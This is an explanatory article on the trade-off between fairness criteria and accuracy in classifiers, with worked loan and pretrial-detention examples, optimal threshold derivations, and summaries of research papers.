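Zhao and Gordon were mainly interested in fair representations. A neural network turns the facts about a person into an internal list of numbers, called the representation, and bases its prediction on that list. If the representation contains no information about the person's group, every classifier that uses it satisfies parity, so the bound applies to all of them.

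To test this, they trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income in the Adult data. In their copy of the data, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They then trained versions with an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's gender from the first network's representation. They penalized the first network when the adversary predicted correctly, and tried four penalty strengths. The last column below shows the bound calculated from each measured gap.

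| Penalty strength | Overall error | Sum of group error rates | Parity gap | Smallest sum the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points | 16.5 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points | 16.9 points |

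Errors rose as the gap shrank. These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the experiment could hardly have contradicted it. Even at exact parity, the bound only requires the groups' error rates to sum to at least 19.7 points, and the sum was already 27.5 for the network without an adversary. Something other than the bound must explain the rise to 36.0.

Much of that rise probably comes from the training method. Strengthening the penalty from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points but added 3.5 points of overall error, so the last network is probably well below the trade-off curve. The network with a penalty of 5 is more informative because it removed most of the gap and lost only 0.9 points of accuracy compared with the original. For comparison, predicting a low income for everyone would meet parity exactly with an overall error of about 24.6%.

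### Sharper limits

In 2019 Zhao and Gordon showed that a classifier could attain their bound in an extreme case, where everyone in one group has a positive outcome and nobody in the other does. In the journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2022) constructed a classifier that meets parity with the best possible accuracy. It starts from the most accurate classifiers without a fairness requirement and randomly changes some of their predictions. They also extended the bound to more than two groups. They found no simple formula for this bound, but a computer can find it efficiently by searching for the common distribution of predictions with the smallest total distance from the groups' distributions of outcomes.

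Despite the bound on errors, a classifier that meets parity can still make useful predictions. In the 60/40 example, it can be 90% accurate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that a stricter requirement on representations rules out useful predictions. If base rates differ and a representation hides group membership both in the population as a whole and among people with the same outcome, it carries no information about the outcome. Representations that hide the group only partly can stay useful, but the more the base rates differ, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive information.

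The original bound gives no answer here because it uses only the two base rates, which don't show how predictable each person is. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the probability that each person has a positive outcome. It uses these probabilities and people's group membership to estimate the lowest error that any classifier could reach at each permitted parity gap or equal opportunity gap. The method doesn't need other facts about each person or a newly trained classifier. On the Adult data, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so they were only approximate. The estimated limit was still below the error of every fairness method in the comparison.

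## What shapes the trade-off curve when predictions are uncertain?

Two banks with the same base rates can lose very different amounts of accuracy when they enforce parity, because the loss depends on which applicants' decisions have to change. Refusing an applicant who would almost certainly repay loses a lot of expected accuracy, while refusing one whose chance of repaying is close to even loses hardly any. If a bank has a score for every applicant, it can calculate the whole trade-off curve from these individual losses.

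### The cost of reversing a decision

Assume that the scores are correct in both groups, so that 55% of the people who score 0.55 would repay whichever group they belong to. Approving someone with score p is the right decision with probability p, and refusing them is right with probability 1 − p. Accuracy is therefore highest if the bank approves everyone above 0.5 and refuses everyone below. Reversing one of those decisions lowers the expected number of correct decisions by the difference between the two probabilities:

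cost of reversing a decision = |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|

If the bank approves 100 applicants who score 0.55, it expects 55 of those decisions to be correct. If it refuses them all instead, it expects 45 to be correct, so each reversal lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1. For applicants who score 0.9, each reversal lowers it by 0.8.

To narrow a parity gap by a given amount, the bank has to reverse a certain number of decisions, and it loses the least accuracy by starting with applicants whose scores are closest to 0.5. The curve is therefore nearly flat at first and gets steeper as the bank reaches applicants about whom it is more certain. A perfect predictor gives only scores of 0 and 1, so every reversal adds one error, which is why its curve was a straight line.

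The curve starts flat only if some people have scores near 0.5. The bank in the first section knew only whether it had approved or refused each person, so each group had just two scores. The applicants it originally refused in Group 1 had a score of 0.53, so approving them was the most accurate decision, and refusing one of them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.07. Those it originally refused in Group 2 had a score of 0.25, so refusing them was the most accurate decision, and approving one of them lowers the expected number by 0.5. The bank's curve therefore had a gentle segment followed by a steep one.

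As the gap closes, the trade-off curve can stay straight or get steeper, but it cannot get flatter. Suppose one rule on the curve has a gap of 10 points and another has no gap. If a bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between them, its accuracy is the average of the two rules' accuracies, and its gap is at most 5 points. The best rule with a 5-point gap must be at least that accurate, so cutting the gap from 5 points to zero loses at least as much accuracy as cutting it from 10 points to 5. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved this for gaps measured as differences. They caution that their proof does not cover ratios of selection rates, such as the one in the four-fifths rule.

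### An example with evenly spread scores

Suppose two groups are the same size. Scores in the first are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and scores in the second from 0 to 0.8. The average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the base rates are the same as in the earlier 60/40 example.

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the bank approves 62.5% of the first group and refuses the other 37.5%. The average score is 0.75 among those approved and 0.35 among those refused, so the bank's accuracy in that group is 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.65 = 71.25%. The second group is a mirror image, so the bank approves 37.5% of it with the same accuracy. The parity gap is 25 percentage points.

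To reach parity, the bank raises the first group's threshold to 0.6 and lowers the second group's to 0.4, so that it approves half of each group. This reverses 12.5% of all decisions, all for people with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Each reversal lowers the probability of a correct decision by 0.1 on average, so accuracy falls by 1.25 points to 70.0%.

| Largest permitted parity gap | Thresholds | Best accuracy | Accuracy lost in this step |
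|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.50, 0.50 | 71.25% | |
| 20 points | 0.52, 0.48 | 71.20% | 0.05 points |
| 15 points | 0.54, 0.46 | 71.05% | 0.15 points |
| 10 points | 0.56, 0.44 | 70.80% | 0.25 points |
| 5 points | 0.58, 0.42 | 70.45% | 0.35 points |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.40 | 70.00% | 0.45 points |

Closing the last 5 points of the gap lowers accuracy nine times as much as closing the first 5. Closing half the gap lowers accuracy a quarter as much as closing all of it, because it takes half as many reversals and each reversal lowers accuracy half as much on average.

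With the same base rates, a perfect predictor lost 10 points of accuracy to parity, and so did a bank that knew only each applicant's group. The loss is the number of reversals times their average cost, and those two banks reached the same total in different ways:

| What the bank knows | Parity gap before | Decisions reversed | Average cost of a reversal | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 20 points | 10% | 1 | 10 points |
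| Only the group | 100 points | 50% | 0.2 | 10 points |
| Evenly spread scores | 25 points | 12.5% | 0.1 | 1.25 points |

Kamiran and Calders' rough estimate implies that changing decisions at random would reduce accuracy by 5.3 points for the evenly spread scores. Changing the least certain decisions instead avoids three quarters of that loss.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use the same sum of |2p − 1| to design a training method. They start from the classifier that meets parity and ask how much accuracy is regained as the permitted gap grows. The gain is largest when many people have scores close to the parity thresholds, because reversing the decisions for those people loses the most accuracy. Their method therefore trains a network to move people's scores toward those thresholds. In their experiments,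 it had better trade-offs than adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary classifier, and it matched methods that need retraining for every permitted gap. But relaxing a limit regains exactly the accuracy that tightening it loses, so a large gain is good only if the classifier that meets parity is still accurate.

### Deriving the best thresholds

In the example, moving both thresholds by the same amount was best because the groups were equally large. To find the best thresholds in general, let λ (lambda) be the amount of accuracy the bank would give up to reduce the gap by one unit. The bank then approves an applicant only if the gain in expected accuracy is larger than λ times the change in the gap.

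Take the group with the higher selection rate as the first group, and let q₁ be its share of all applicants. Approving someone with score p adds 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. It also widens the parity gap, and the smaller the group, the more each approval moves its selection rate. Relative to the whole population, the effect is 1/q₁. The bank should therefore approve a member of the first group if

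2p − 1 > λ/q₁, or equivalently p > ½ + λ/(2q₁)

Approving someone in the second group narrows the gap, so the λ term changes sign and that group's threshold is ½ − λ/(2q₂). Each threshold moves by a constant, which is larger for the smaller group.

No rule with the same gap can be more accurate. A more accurate rule would have a higher value of accuracy minus λ times the gap, but these thresholds already make the best choice for every applicant by that measure. To meet a limit on the gap, the bank raises λ from zero until the gap is small enough. In the example, q₁ and q₂ are both ½ and parity requires λ = 0.1, which gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. λ is also the slope of the curve, so the last one-point reduction in the gap before exact parity lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point, compared with half a point for the perfect predictor.

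Equal opportunity needs a different weight, because only people who would repay count toward a true positive rate. An applicant with score p counts as p of a repayer. For equal false positive rates, which some researchers call predictive equality, the same applicant counts as 1 − p of a defaulter. Let r₁ be the share of all applicants who are in the first group and would repay, and d₁ the share who are in the first group and would default:

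| Criterion | Effect of approving a first-group applicant on the gap | Threshold for the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1/q₁ | ½ + λ/(2q₁) |
| Equal opportunity | p/r₁ | 1/(2 − λ/r₁) |
| Equal false positive rates | (1 − p)/d₁ | (d₁ + λ)/(2d₁ + λ) |

The second group's thresholds have the same form, with its own shares and −λ in place of λ. Menon and Williamson describe the corrections in the first two rows as additive and multiplicative, respectively. Parity subtracts a constant from everyone's score in the first group, while equal opportunity multiplies those scores by a constant.

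Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that these thresholds are optimal at every permitted gap. (Their corollary on parity omits the 2 in front of q₁ in one formula, but their general theorem includes it.) They used the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on how to design the statistical test that detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms. The bank's problem is similar because it must maximize accuracy without exceeding the permitted gap. They also proved that the gap never grows as λ rises, so a computer can find the right λ quickly by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

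Equalized odds limits two differences, so it needs two prices, one for each error rate. The combined effect of an approval is still a straight-line function of p, so the result is again one threshold per group. In some populations no pair of thresholds equalizes both rates at a useful level of accuracy, and the bank must then make some decisions by lottery. In the example, the symmetry between the groups means that a pair exists:

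| Requirement | Thresholds | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500, 0.500 | 71.25% | 25 points | 17.2 points | 17.2 points |
| Equal opportunity | 0.562, 0.429 | 70.7% | 8.4 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Equalized odds | 0.567, 0.433 | 70.7% | 8.3 points | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 0.600, 0.400 | 70.0% | 0 | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |

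Meeting equalized odds lowers accuracy by 0.56 points, less than half as much as meeting parity, so its curve is not flat either. As the bank moves its thresholds from 0.5 toward the ones that meet parity, it passes the ones that meet equalized odds. Each step up to that point narrows both the equalized-odds gap and the parity gap. The remaining parity gap equals the 20-point difference in base rates times the classifier's skill of 0.41. Closing it lowers accuracy by another 0.69 points.

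### Why a common threshold gives unequal error rates

Before any adjustment, the bank in the example applied one threshold to everyone, and its scores were correct in both groups. It still approved 78% of repayers in the first group and only 61% in the second, with false positive rates of 39% and 22%.

This happens because people with the same outcome have different average scores in the two groups. Repayers average 0.69 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. Many of the second group's repayers looked like poor risks on the information the bank had, so they fell below the threshold. People who would default average 0.47 in the first group and 0.31 in the second, so more of the first group's defaulters scored above the threshold.

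In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) relate this to a problem economists call infra-marginality. A decision maker who holds one group to a harsher standard uses a different threshold for that group, which directly affects the people with scores near the threshold. Selection rates and error rates also depend on people with scores far from it, so these rates can differ between groups even when the thresholds are the same.

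Equal base rates don't remove the problem. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 in one group and from 0 to 1 in another. Half of each group would repay, and a threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group, so parity holds. But the bank approves 60% of repayers in the first group and 75% in the second, with false positive rates of 40% and 25%, because it has better information about the second group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made a similar point with simulated groups with equal average risk but a different spread. With their threshold, the group with more people at very high risk also had a higher selection rate, so parity failed as well.

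### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. A positive prediction here means that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and it leads to detention. They assumed that each detention does as much harm as c violent crimes, so detaining someone is worthwhile if their risk is above c. Reversing a decision then causes a net loss of |p − c|, and the unconstrained threshold is c instead of ½. A lender could choose a threshold in the same way by comparing the loss on a bad loan with the profit on a good one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best for society.

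They proved that a single threshold is best without a fairness requirement, and that group-specific thresholds are best under either parity or equal false positive rates. Parity requires detaining the same share of each group, so the rule that prevents the most crime detains the riskiest people in each group.

Suppose a rule that equalizes false positive rates detains ten people with a 10% risk while releasing people from the same group with a 40% risk. Releasing the ten reduces the expected number of needless detentions by nine. Each person with a 40% risk adds only 0.6 to that number, so the court can detain 15 of them without changing the false positive rate. It then expects to prevent six crimes instead of one. Any rule that releases riskier people while detaining less risky people from the same group can be improved this way, so only threshold rules can be optimal.

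To estimate the trade-off in practice, the researchers used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained their own risk model on the available facts about each defendant except race. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Requirement | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
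|---|---|---|
| Parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" means the defendant would have been released under the single threshold. That threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

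These figures are for closing the gaps completely, which is where the losses on the curve are largest. By the coin-toss argument, halving the 22-point gap in detention rates would have raised violent crime by at most 4.5%, and probably by less. The estimates also treat arrest as the true outcome. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the data overstate the difference in risk, and the true losses from closing the gap would be smaller than those in the table.

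Corbett-Davies and colleagues see needing different thresholds for different groups as a conflict between two ideas of equality, because a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard. They also show that a single threshold can hide discrimination. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. Its algorithm uses prior arrests to assign Black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but assigns every white defendant 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones. Equal thresholds are therefore meaningful only if the scores use the available information equally well for both groups.

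### Rules that cannot see the group

Many decision makers may not use group membership, at least not openly. Menon and Williamson derived the best rule for that case, and published the work the following year as *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018). The rule needs a second score, g, which is the probability that an applicant belongs to the first group, given the other facts about them. With two equally large groups, the formula for parity becomes

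approve if p > ½ + λ(2g − 1)

If g is 1 or 0, this gives the two group thresholds from before. With λ = 0.1, an applicant who is 80% likely to belong to the first group faces a threshold of 0.56, and one who is equally likely to belong to either group faces a threshold of 0.5. People in the same group can therefore face different thresholds, depending on how typical of the group they appear.

The loss now depends on how closely the two scores, p and g, move together, which Menon and Williamson call alignment. If the applicants who are likely to repay are also likely to belong to the first group, the unconstrained rule produces a large gap, and correcting it reverses many decisions. If g has little to do with p, approval is only weakly related to a person's group, and the unconstrained rule's gap may already be within the permitted limit. Menon and Williamson proved that the curve is flat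 until the permitted gap falls below that of the most accurate rule. Beyond that point, the loss is the sum over reversed decisions, each weighted by the score's distance from the threshold.

They illustrate this with a single feature, x, spread evenly from −1 to 1. The outcome is positive whenever x is above zero, and a person belongs to the group whenever x is above some cut-off t. At t = 0, group and outcome coincide. As t rises, they overlap less, and a wider range of limits leaves accuracy unchanged. Where a limit reduces accuracy, the trade-off curve is straight because the outcomes are certain. If the probability of a positive outcome instead rises smoothly from 27% at x = −1 to 73% at x = 1, that part of the curve bends. Raising t also makes the group smaller, so the illustration doesn't separate the effect of less overlap from the effect of group size.

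An algorithm can in effect apply different thresholds to different groups even when it isn't given group membership. Wilms and Heitz took an existing method that trains classifiers for both accuracy and parity, and ran it on the Adult income data without the protected attribute. At a parity gap of 5 points, the classifier's decisions resembled the best group-specific thresholds, lower for one group and higher for the other, except that the share of people with a positive prediction rose gradually around each threshold instead of jumping. The other features had apparently revealed enough about group membership. Wilms and Heitz ask how the law, if it treats explicit group thresholds as discrimination, should treat an algorithm that makes nearly the same decisions without being told anyone's group.

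### When the best rule refuses the strongest candidates

Wilms and Heitz proved that optimal rules don't always approve the people with the highest scores in each group, as all the optimal rules so far have done. Their theorem covers many measures of fairness, including ones based on how much people benefit from a decision and ones that aim to help the worst-off group. For each of these measures, every rule on the trade-off curve uses one threshold per group, but it may be an upper threshold, where the rule approves people who score below it and refuses those above.

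An upper threshold can be optimal when the effect of an approval on the fairness measure changes sign between a score of 0 and a score of 1. The sign doesn't change under parity, because every approval raises the group's selection rate, or under equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, because the weights p and 1 − p are never negative. It does change when the fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average benefit from a medical treatment that saves patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. If treatment is worth +1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, its expected value to a patient with score p is 2p − 1, which is negative below 0.5.

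In Wilms and Heitz's example, two groups are equally large, and the average chance of having the disease is 45% in the first and 62.5% in the second. The decision maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness requirement it treats everyone whose score is above one third. The second group then benefits more. To narrow the gap, the decision maker starts by raising the first group's threshold, which spares some patients a treatment likely to harm them. It also lowers the second group's threshold, which means treating more patients who probably don't have the disease. When the gap is down to 0.18, the first group's threshold is 0.42 and the decision maker treats everyone in the second group.

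To narrow the gap further, the decision maker begins to refuse treatment in the second group, starting with the patients most likely to be sick, because this loses the least for a given reduction in the group's total benefit. By refusing a patient who is certainly sick, the decision maker loses 1 and lowers the total by 1. Refusing a patient with a score of 0.6 loses 0.4 but lowers the total by only 0.2, so lowering it by 1 would take five such refusals and lose 2. At a gap of zero, the decision maker does considerably better with this rule than with the best rule that treats the highest scores first.

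Few doctors would accept this rule, even though it is optimal on both measures. A gap in average benefit can be closed by harming the better-off group as well as by helping the worse-off group, and the measure does not protect the patients with the greatest need. Wilms and Heitz note that other researchers have discussed such outcomes as cherry-picking or unfairness within groups, and they warn that an opaque model trained for the best trade-off could produce them without anyone noticing. Their theorem applies to one fairness measure at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds.

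## When does equalized odds cost accuracy?

A perfect predictor meets equalized odds with no loss of accuracy, but real predictors make errors, often more in one group than in another. Adjusting a bank's decisions doesn't give it any new information about the group it predicts badly, so equalized odds sometimes requires the bank to make worse decisions about the other group. Hardt and colleagues used a diagram of the error rates possible in each group to work out when this happens.

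### The error rates each group can reach

The diagram has the false positive rate on its horizontal axis and the true positive rate on its vertical axis. Refusing everyone puts a group in the bottom left corner, approving everyone puts it in the top right, and approving by lottery puts it on the diagonal between them. A perfect predictor is in the top left corner. As a bank lowers its score threshold for approval, the group's point moves from the bottom left to the top right along a path called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The higher the curve, the better the scores separate people who would repay from people who would default.

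A bank that has only yes-or-no predictions starts with a single point for each group. In the first section, the bank's true and false positive rates were 80% and 30% in Group 1, and 70% and 10% in Group 2. It can reach other points by lottery. If it refuses a random share of the applicants it had approved, both rates fall in proportion, and the point moves straight toward the bottom left corner. If it approves a random share of those it had refused, the point moves straight toward the top right corner. By combining these moves, the bank can reach every point in the triangle between the original point and the two corners. (It could also reverse its predictions and reach points below the diagonal, but those are worse than a lottery.)

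Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both triangles. For this bank, the most accurate shared point has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 29%. To reach it, the bank refuses about 3 of the 70 applicants it had approved in Group 1 and approves about 12 of the 60 it had refused in Group 2. Accuracy is then 74.5%.

Equal opportunity requires only that the two groups have the same true positive rate. The bank can leave its decisions for Group 2 unchanged and lower Group 1's true positive rate to 70% by refusing an eighth of the Group 1 applicants it had approved. Accuracy is then 75.4%, which is below the 80% the bank could reach without a fairness requirement but above the 71.5% it could reach under parity.

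With scores, each group's region is the area between the diagonal and its ROC curve, and lotteries fill in any dents in the curve. A classifier that meets equalized odds can't go above either curve, so the lower curve sets the limit. If one curve is lower everywhere, the group with the higher curve has to move to a point inside its region, which no single threshold can reach. The bank then needs two thresholds for that group. It approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by lottery in between.

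The bank can avoid a lottery if the curves cross at a useful point. In the previous section's example with evenly spread scores, they cross at a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 29%, so one ordinary threshold per group is enough. Equal opportunity doesn't need a lottery when scores vary continuously, because both curves then include every true positive rate.

The bank can make these adjustments without retraining its model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes them as a standard tool for controlling error rates, and often a first step before researchers consider other goals.

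### When one group is harder to predict

Suppose again that two equally large groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, but that the bank's yes-or-no predictor works better for the first group. Its true and false positive rates are 90% and 10% in the first group, and 70% and 30% in the second. So it is 90% accurate in the first group, 70% accurate in the second, and 80% accurate overall.

The second group's triangle lies entirely inside the first group's. The best shared point is therefore the second group's current point, and the bank has to bring the first group down to it. To do this, the bank refuses a random quarter of the first-group applicants it had approved and approves a random quarter of those it had refused. Accuracy in the first group falls from 90% to 70%.

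| Requirement | First group, true / false positive rate | Second group, true / false positive rate | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 10% | 70% / 30% | 80% | 12 points | 20 points |
| Parity | 90% / 10% | 77% / 46% | 76.7% | 0 | 36 points |
| Equal opportunity | 70% / 8% | 70% / 30% | 74.4% | 1 point | 22 points |
| Equalized odds | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 70% | 8 points | 0 |

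Here, parity lowers accuracy the least even though it ignores outcomes. The bank meets it by approving 12 of every 54 applicants it had refused in the second group. About 78% of these newly approved applicants would default, so accuracy in that group falls by 6.7 points and overall accuracy by half as much. Equal opportunity lowers accuracy more because the bank has to refuse two ninths of the applicants it had approved in the first group, and 93% of them would repay.

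Equalized odds lowers accuracy the most, and it changes decisions only in the first group. Of every 100 applicants in that group, 42 repayers get a loan instead of 54, and 12 defaulters get one instead of 4.

If half of each group would repay and the error rates stayed the same, the bank would approve half of each group. It would already meet parity, so requiring parity would not lower its accuracy, but requiring equalized odds would still lower it from 80% to 70%.

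The equalized odds curve in this example is a straight line. Each one-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by half a point, the same rate at which parity lowered the perfect predictor's accuracy when the base rates were 60% and 40%.

*Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) gives another loan example, in which accuracy can reach 83.3% without a fairness requirement but only about 79.5% with Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds. Optimizing for equalized odds also widened the gap between the groups in the amount lent, which neither error rate measures.

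### When both groups are equally predictable

Equalized odds can reduce accuracy even if the groups have the same ROC curve. The most accurate point on the curve depends on the base rate. For example, a bank should approve applicants more readily when more of them would repay. As Bargh and colleagues illustrate, a classifier with a shared curve meets equalized odds if both groups use the same point on it. If the base rates differ, that point usually can't be the most accurate one for both groups.

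This loss is often smaller than the loss from unequal predictability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a positive prediction labels someone high-risk and the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| Group and threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of high-risk labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 0.50 | 71.8% | 26.7% | 73.1% |
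| Group B, 0.50 | 47.4% | 9.3% | 68.5% |
| Group B, 0.30 | 73.4% | 26.9% | 53.9% |

Lowering group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 moves group B almost exactly to group A's point, so the groups are about equally predictable there. Overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%. A high-risk label also becomes much less reliable in group B than in group A, which is the conflict with calibration described earlier.

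### Can accuracy and equal opportunity agree?

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that accuracy and equal opportunity need not conflict. They attribute the conflict to features that measure one group less well than the other, often because of unequal opportunities in the past. They assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and that a classifier with access to people's real abilities could be as accurate as possible and still meet equal opportunity. Their main analysis also assumes equally large groups in which half the people have a positive outcome.

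The paper's numerical example uses exam scores, which have a standard deviation of 1 among people in the same group with the same outcome. In the privileged group, unqualified applicants average 0 and qualified ones average 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. The most accurate cutoff is halfway between the averages, which is 2 in the privileged group and 2.5 in the other. (The paper gives the second cutoff as 1.5, apparently by mistake.) With these cutoffs, the decision maker refuses 2.3% of qualified applicants in the privileged group and 6.7% in the other.

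Dutta and colleagues meet equal opportunity by lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2. This raises the group's false positive rate from 6.7% to 15.9% and lowers accuracy within the group from 93.3% to 90.9%. (They use an approximation called Chernoff information, but the rates given here are exact.) They then imagine ideal data in which unqualified applicants in the disadvantaged group also average 0. On those data, the same cutoff of 2 is the most accurate choice for both groups, with an accuracy of 97.7%.

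They prove that ideal data of this kind always exist in their setting, and conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data instead of data that reflect bias. But the proof works whether or not the recorded features are biased, and they acknowledge that more than one ideal dataset can satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore can't show that a particular gap comes from bad measurement. And because the recorded outcomes are assumed to be correct, the extra people the classifier approves really are unqualified. A decision maker who has only the recorded scores still has to bear those errors.

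The loss depends on how the decision maker equalizes the rates. Qualified applicants average 4 in both groups, so any common cutoff meets equal opportunity. The best common cutoff, about 2.3, lowers overall accuracy from 95.5% to 95.1%. Dutta and colleagues' adjustment lowers it to 94.3% because it leaves the privileged group's decisions unchanged.

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that for some data, no classifier that meets equal opportunity is more accurate than the better of two constant policies, approving everyone or refusing everyone. This can happen only if the features leave some outcomes uncertain, because a perfect predictor would meet equal opportunity.

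One of their examples, scaled up to 800 applicants, looks like this:

| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 45% |
| First | 100 | 75% |
| Second | 200 | 75% |
| Second | 200 | 80% |

Approving everyone is 65% accurate. Without a fairness requirement, the bank would refuse the 300 applicants who are more likely to default than repay, which would raise accuracy to 68.75%. But those 300 include 135 of the first group's 210 repayers, so the true positive rate would be 36% in the first group and 100% in the second.

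Refusing only some of them doesn't help. For every 10 that the bank refuses, it gains one correct decision on average. But it also loses 2.1% of the first group's repayers, so equal opportunity requires it to refuse the same share of repayers in the second group. The way to do that while losing the fewest correct decisions is to refuse about nine people with a 75% chance of repaying, which loses more than four. The bank therefore makes more correct decisions by approving everyone. Equalized odds includes equal opportunity, so it can't allow higher accuracy.

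The problem arises because the second group contains nobody the bank would want to refuse. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a classifier can meet equal opportunity and be more accurate than either approving everyone or refusing everyone if each group includes some people with a chance above 50% and some with a chance below it. If refusing everyone is the more accurate of those two policies, the bank can improve on it by approving a few high-chance people in each group, in numbers that give both groups the same true positive rate. Each approval raises expected accuracy. If approving everyone is more accurate, the bank can instead refuse a few low-chance people in each group. The condition guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny.

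The two papers make different assumptions, so their results don't contradict each other:

| | Dutta and colleagues | Pinzón and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to measure accuracy | Ideal data | The data as given |
| Base rates | 50% in both groups in the main analysis | Can differ; 52.5% and 77.5% in the example |
| Chances of a positive outcome | Above and below 50% in each group | All above 50% in one group in the example |

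If half of a group has a positive outcome and the features are informative, some members must have a chance of a positive outcome above 50% and others below 50%. Pinzón and colleagues' impossibility therefore can't arise in Dutta and colleagues' main setting, even on the recorded data. A smaller loss of accuracy can still occur, and Dutta and colleagues prove that it does when positive and negative outcomes are harder to separate in one group than in the other. Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether their impossibility arises only when the data are themselves unfair in some sense.

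A more recent reply gives exact conditions for avoiding the trade-off. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, call data ideal if the best classifier meets a fairness criterion exactly, however the decision maker weighs the two kinds of error. They point out that equalizing Dutta and colleagues' measure of separability doesn't guarantee equal opportunity in this sense. For a single feature that follows a normal distribution within each group and outcome, they prove that data are ideal for equal opportunity only under three conditions:

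- The groups have the same base rate.
- The distance between the average feature values of people with positive and negative outcomes, measured in standard deviations, is the same in both groups.
- The ratio between the standard deviations for the two outcomes is also the same.

The most accurate classifier then also satisfies parity and equalized odds. So on data where equal opportunity never reduces accuracy, parity doesn't reduce it either, and the choice between the criteria doesn't affect accuracy.

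### Better information about the worse-predicted group

In the example where one group was harder to predict, a bank could recover all the accuracy lost to equalized odds by predicting the second group as accurately as the first. The table shows the bank's best accuracy as the second group's error rates improve while the first group's stay at 90% and 10%.

| Second group, true / false positive rate | No requirement | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Parity |
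|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 80% | 70% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| 80% / 20% | 85% | 80% | 82.2% | 80.0% |
| 90% / 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 83.1% |

Better predictions for the second group raise accuracy twice as fast under equalized odds as they do without a requirement, because the bank can also stop deliberately worsening its decisions about the first group. Improving the predictor for the first group alone would not raise accuracy under equalized odds. As predictions for the second group improve, the accuracy loss from parity grows from 3.3 points to 6.9, because the bank has to overrule increasingly accurate predictions. The two criteria reduce accuracy by the same amount when the second group's rates are 80% and 20%.

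Dutta and colleagues prove that new data helps only if it contains information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In their exam example, they give the disadvantaged group a second test, on which qualified applicants average 2 and unqualified ones average 1. The second test raises accuracy in the disadvantaged group from 90.9% to 92.7% when the group's true positive rate is held equal to the privileged group's.

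Extra tests can also burden the people who have to take them. Dutta and colleagues respond that applicants often want a chance to provide more information, such as in a job interview after a résumé check, and that an institution can collect the new information from everyone. But as shown earlier, the equalized odds gap can grow if the new information mainly improves predictions for the group that is already easier to predict.

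In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) study more generally how an algorithm's inputs shape the trade-off. They measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' overall error rates. They call inputs "group-balanced" if each group's best algorithm makes fewer errors in that group than in the other, and "group-skewed" otherwise. Inputs may be group-skewed if, for instance, a hospital records medical data more accurately for high-income patients than for low-income ones.

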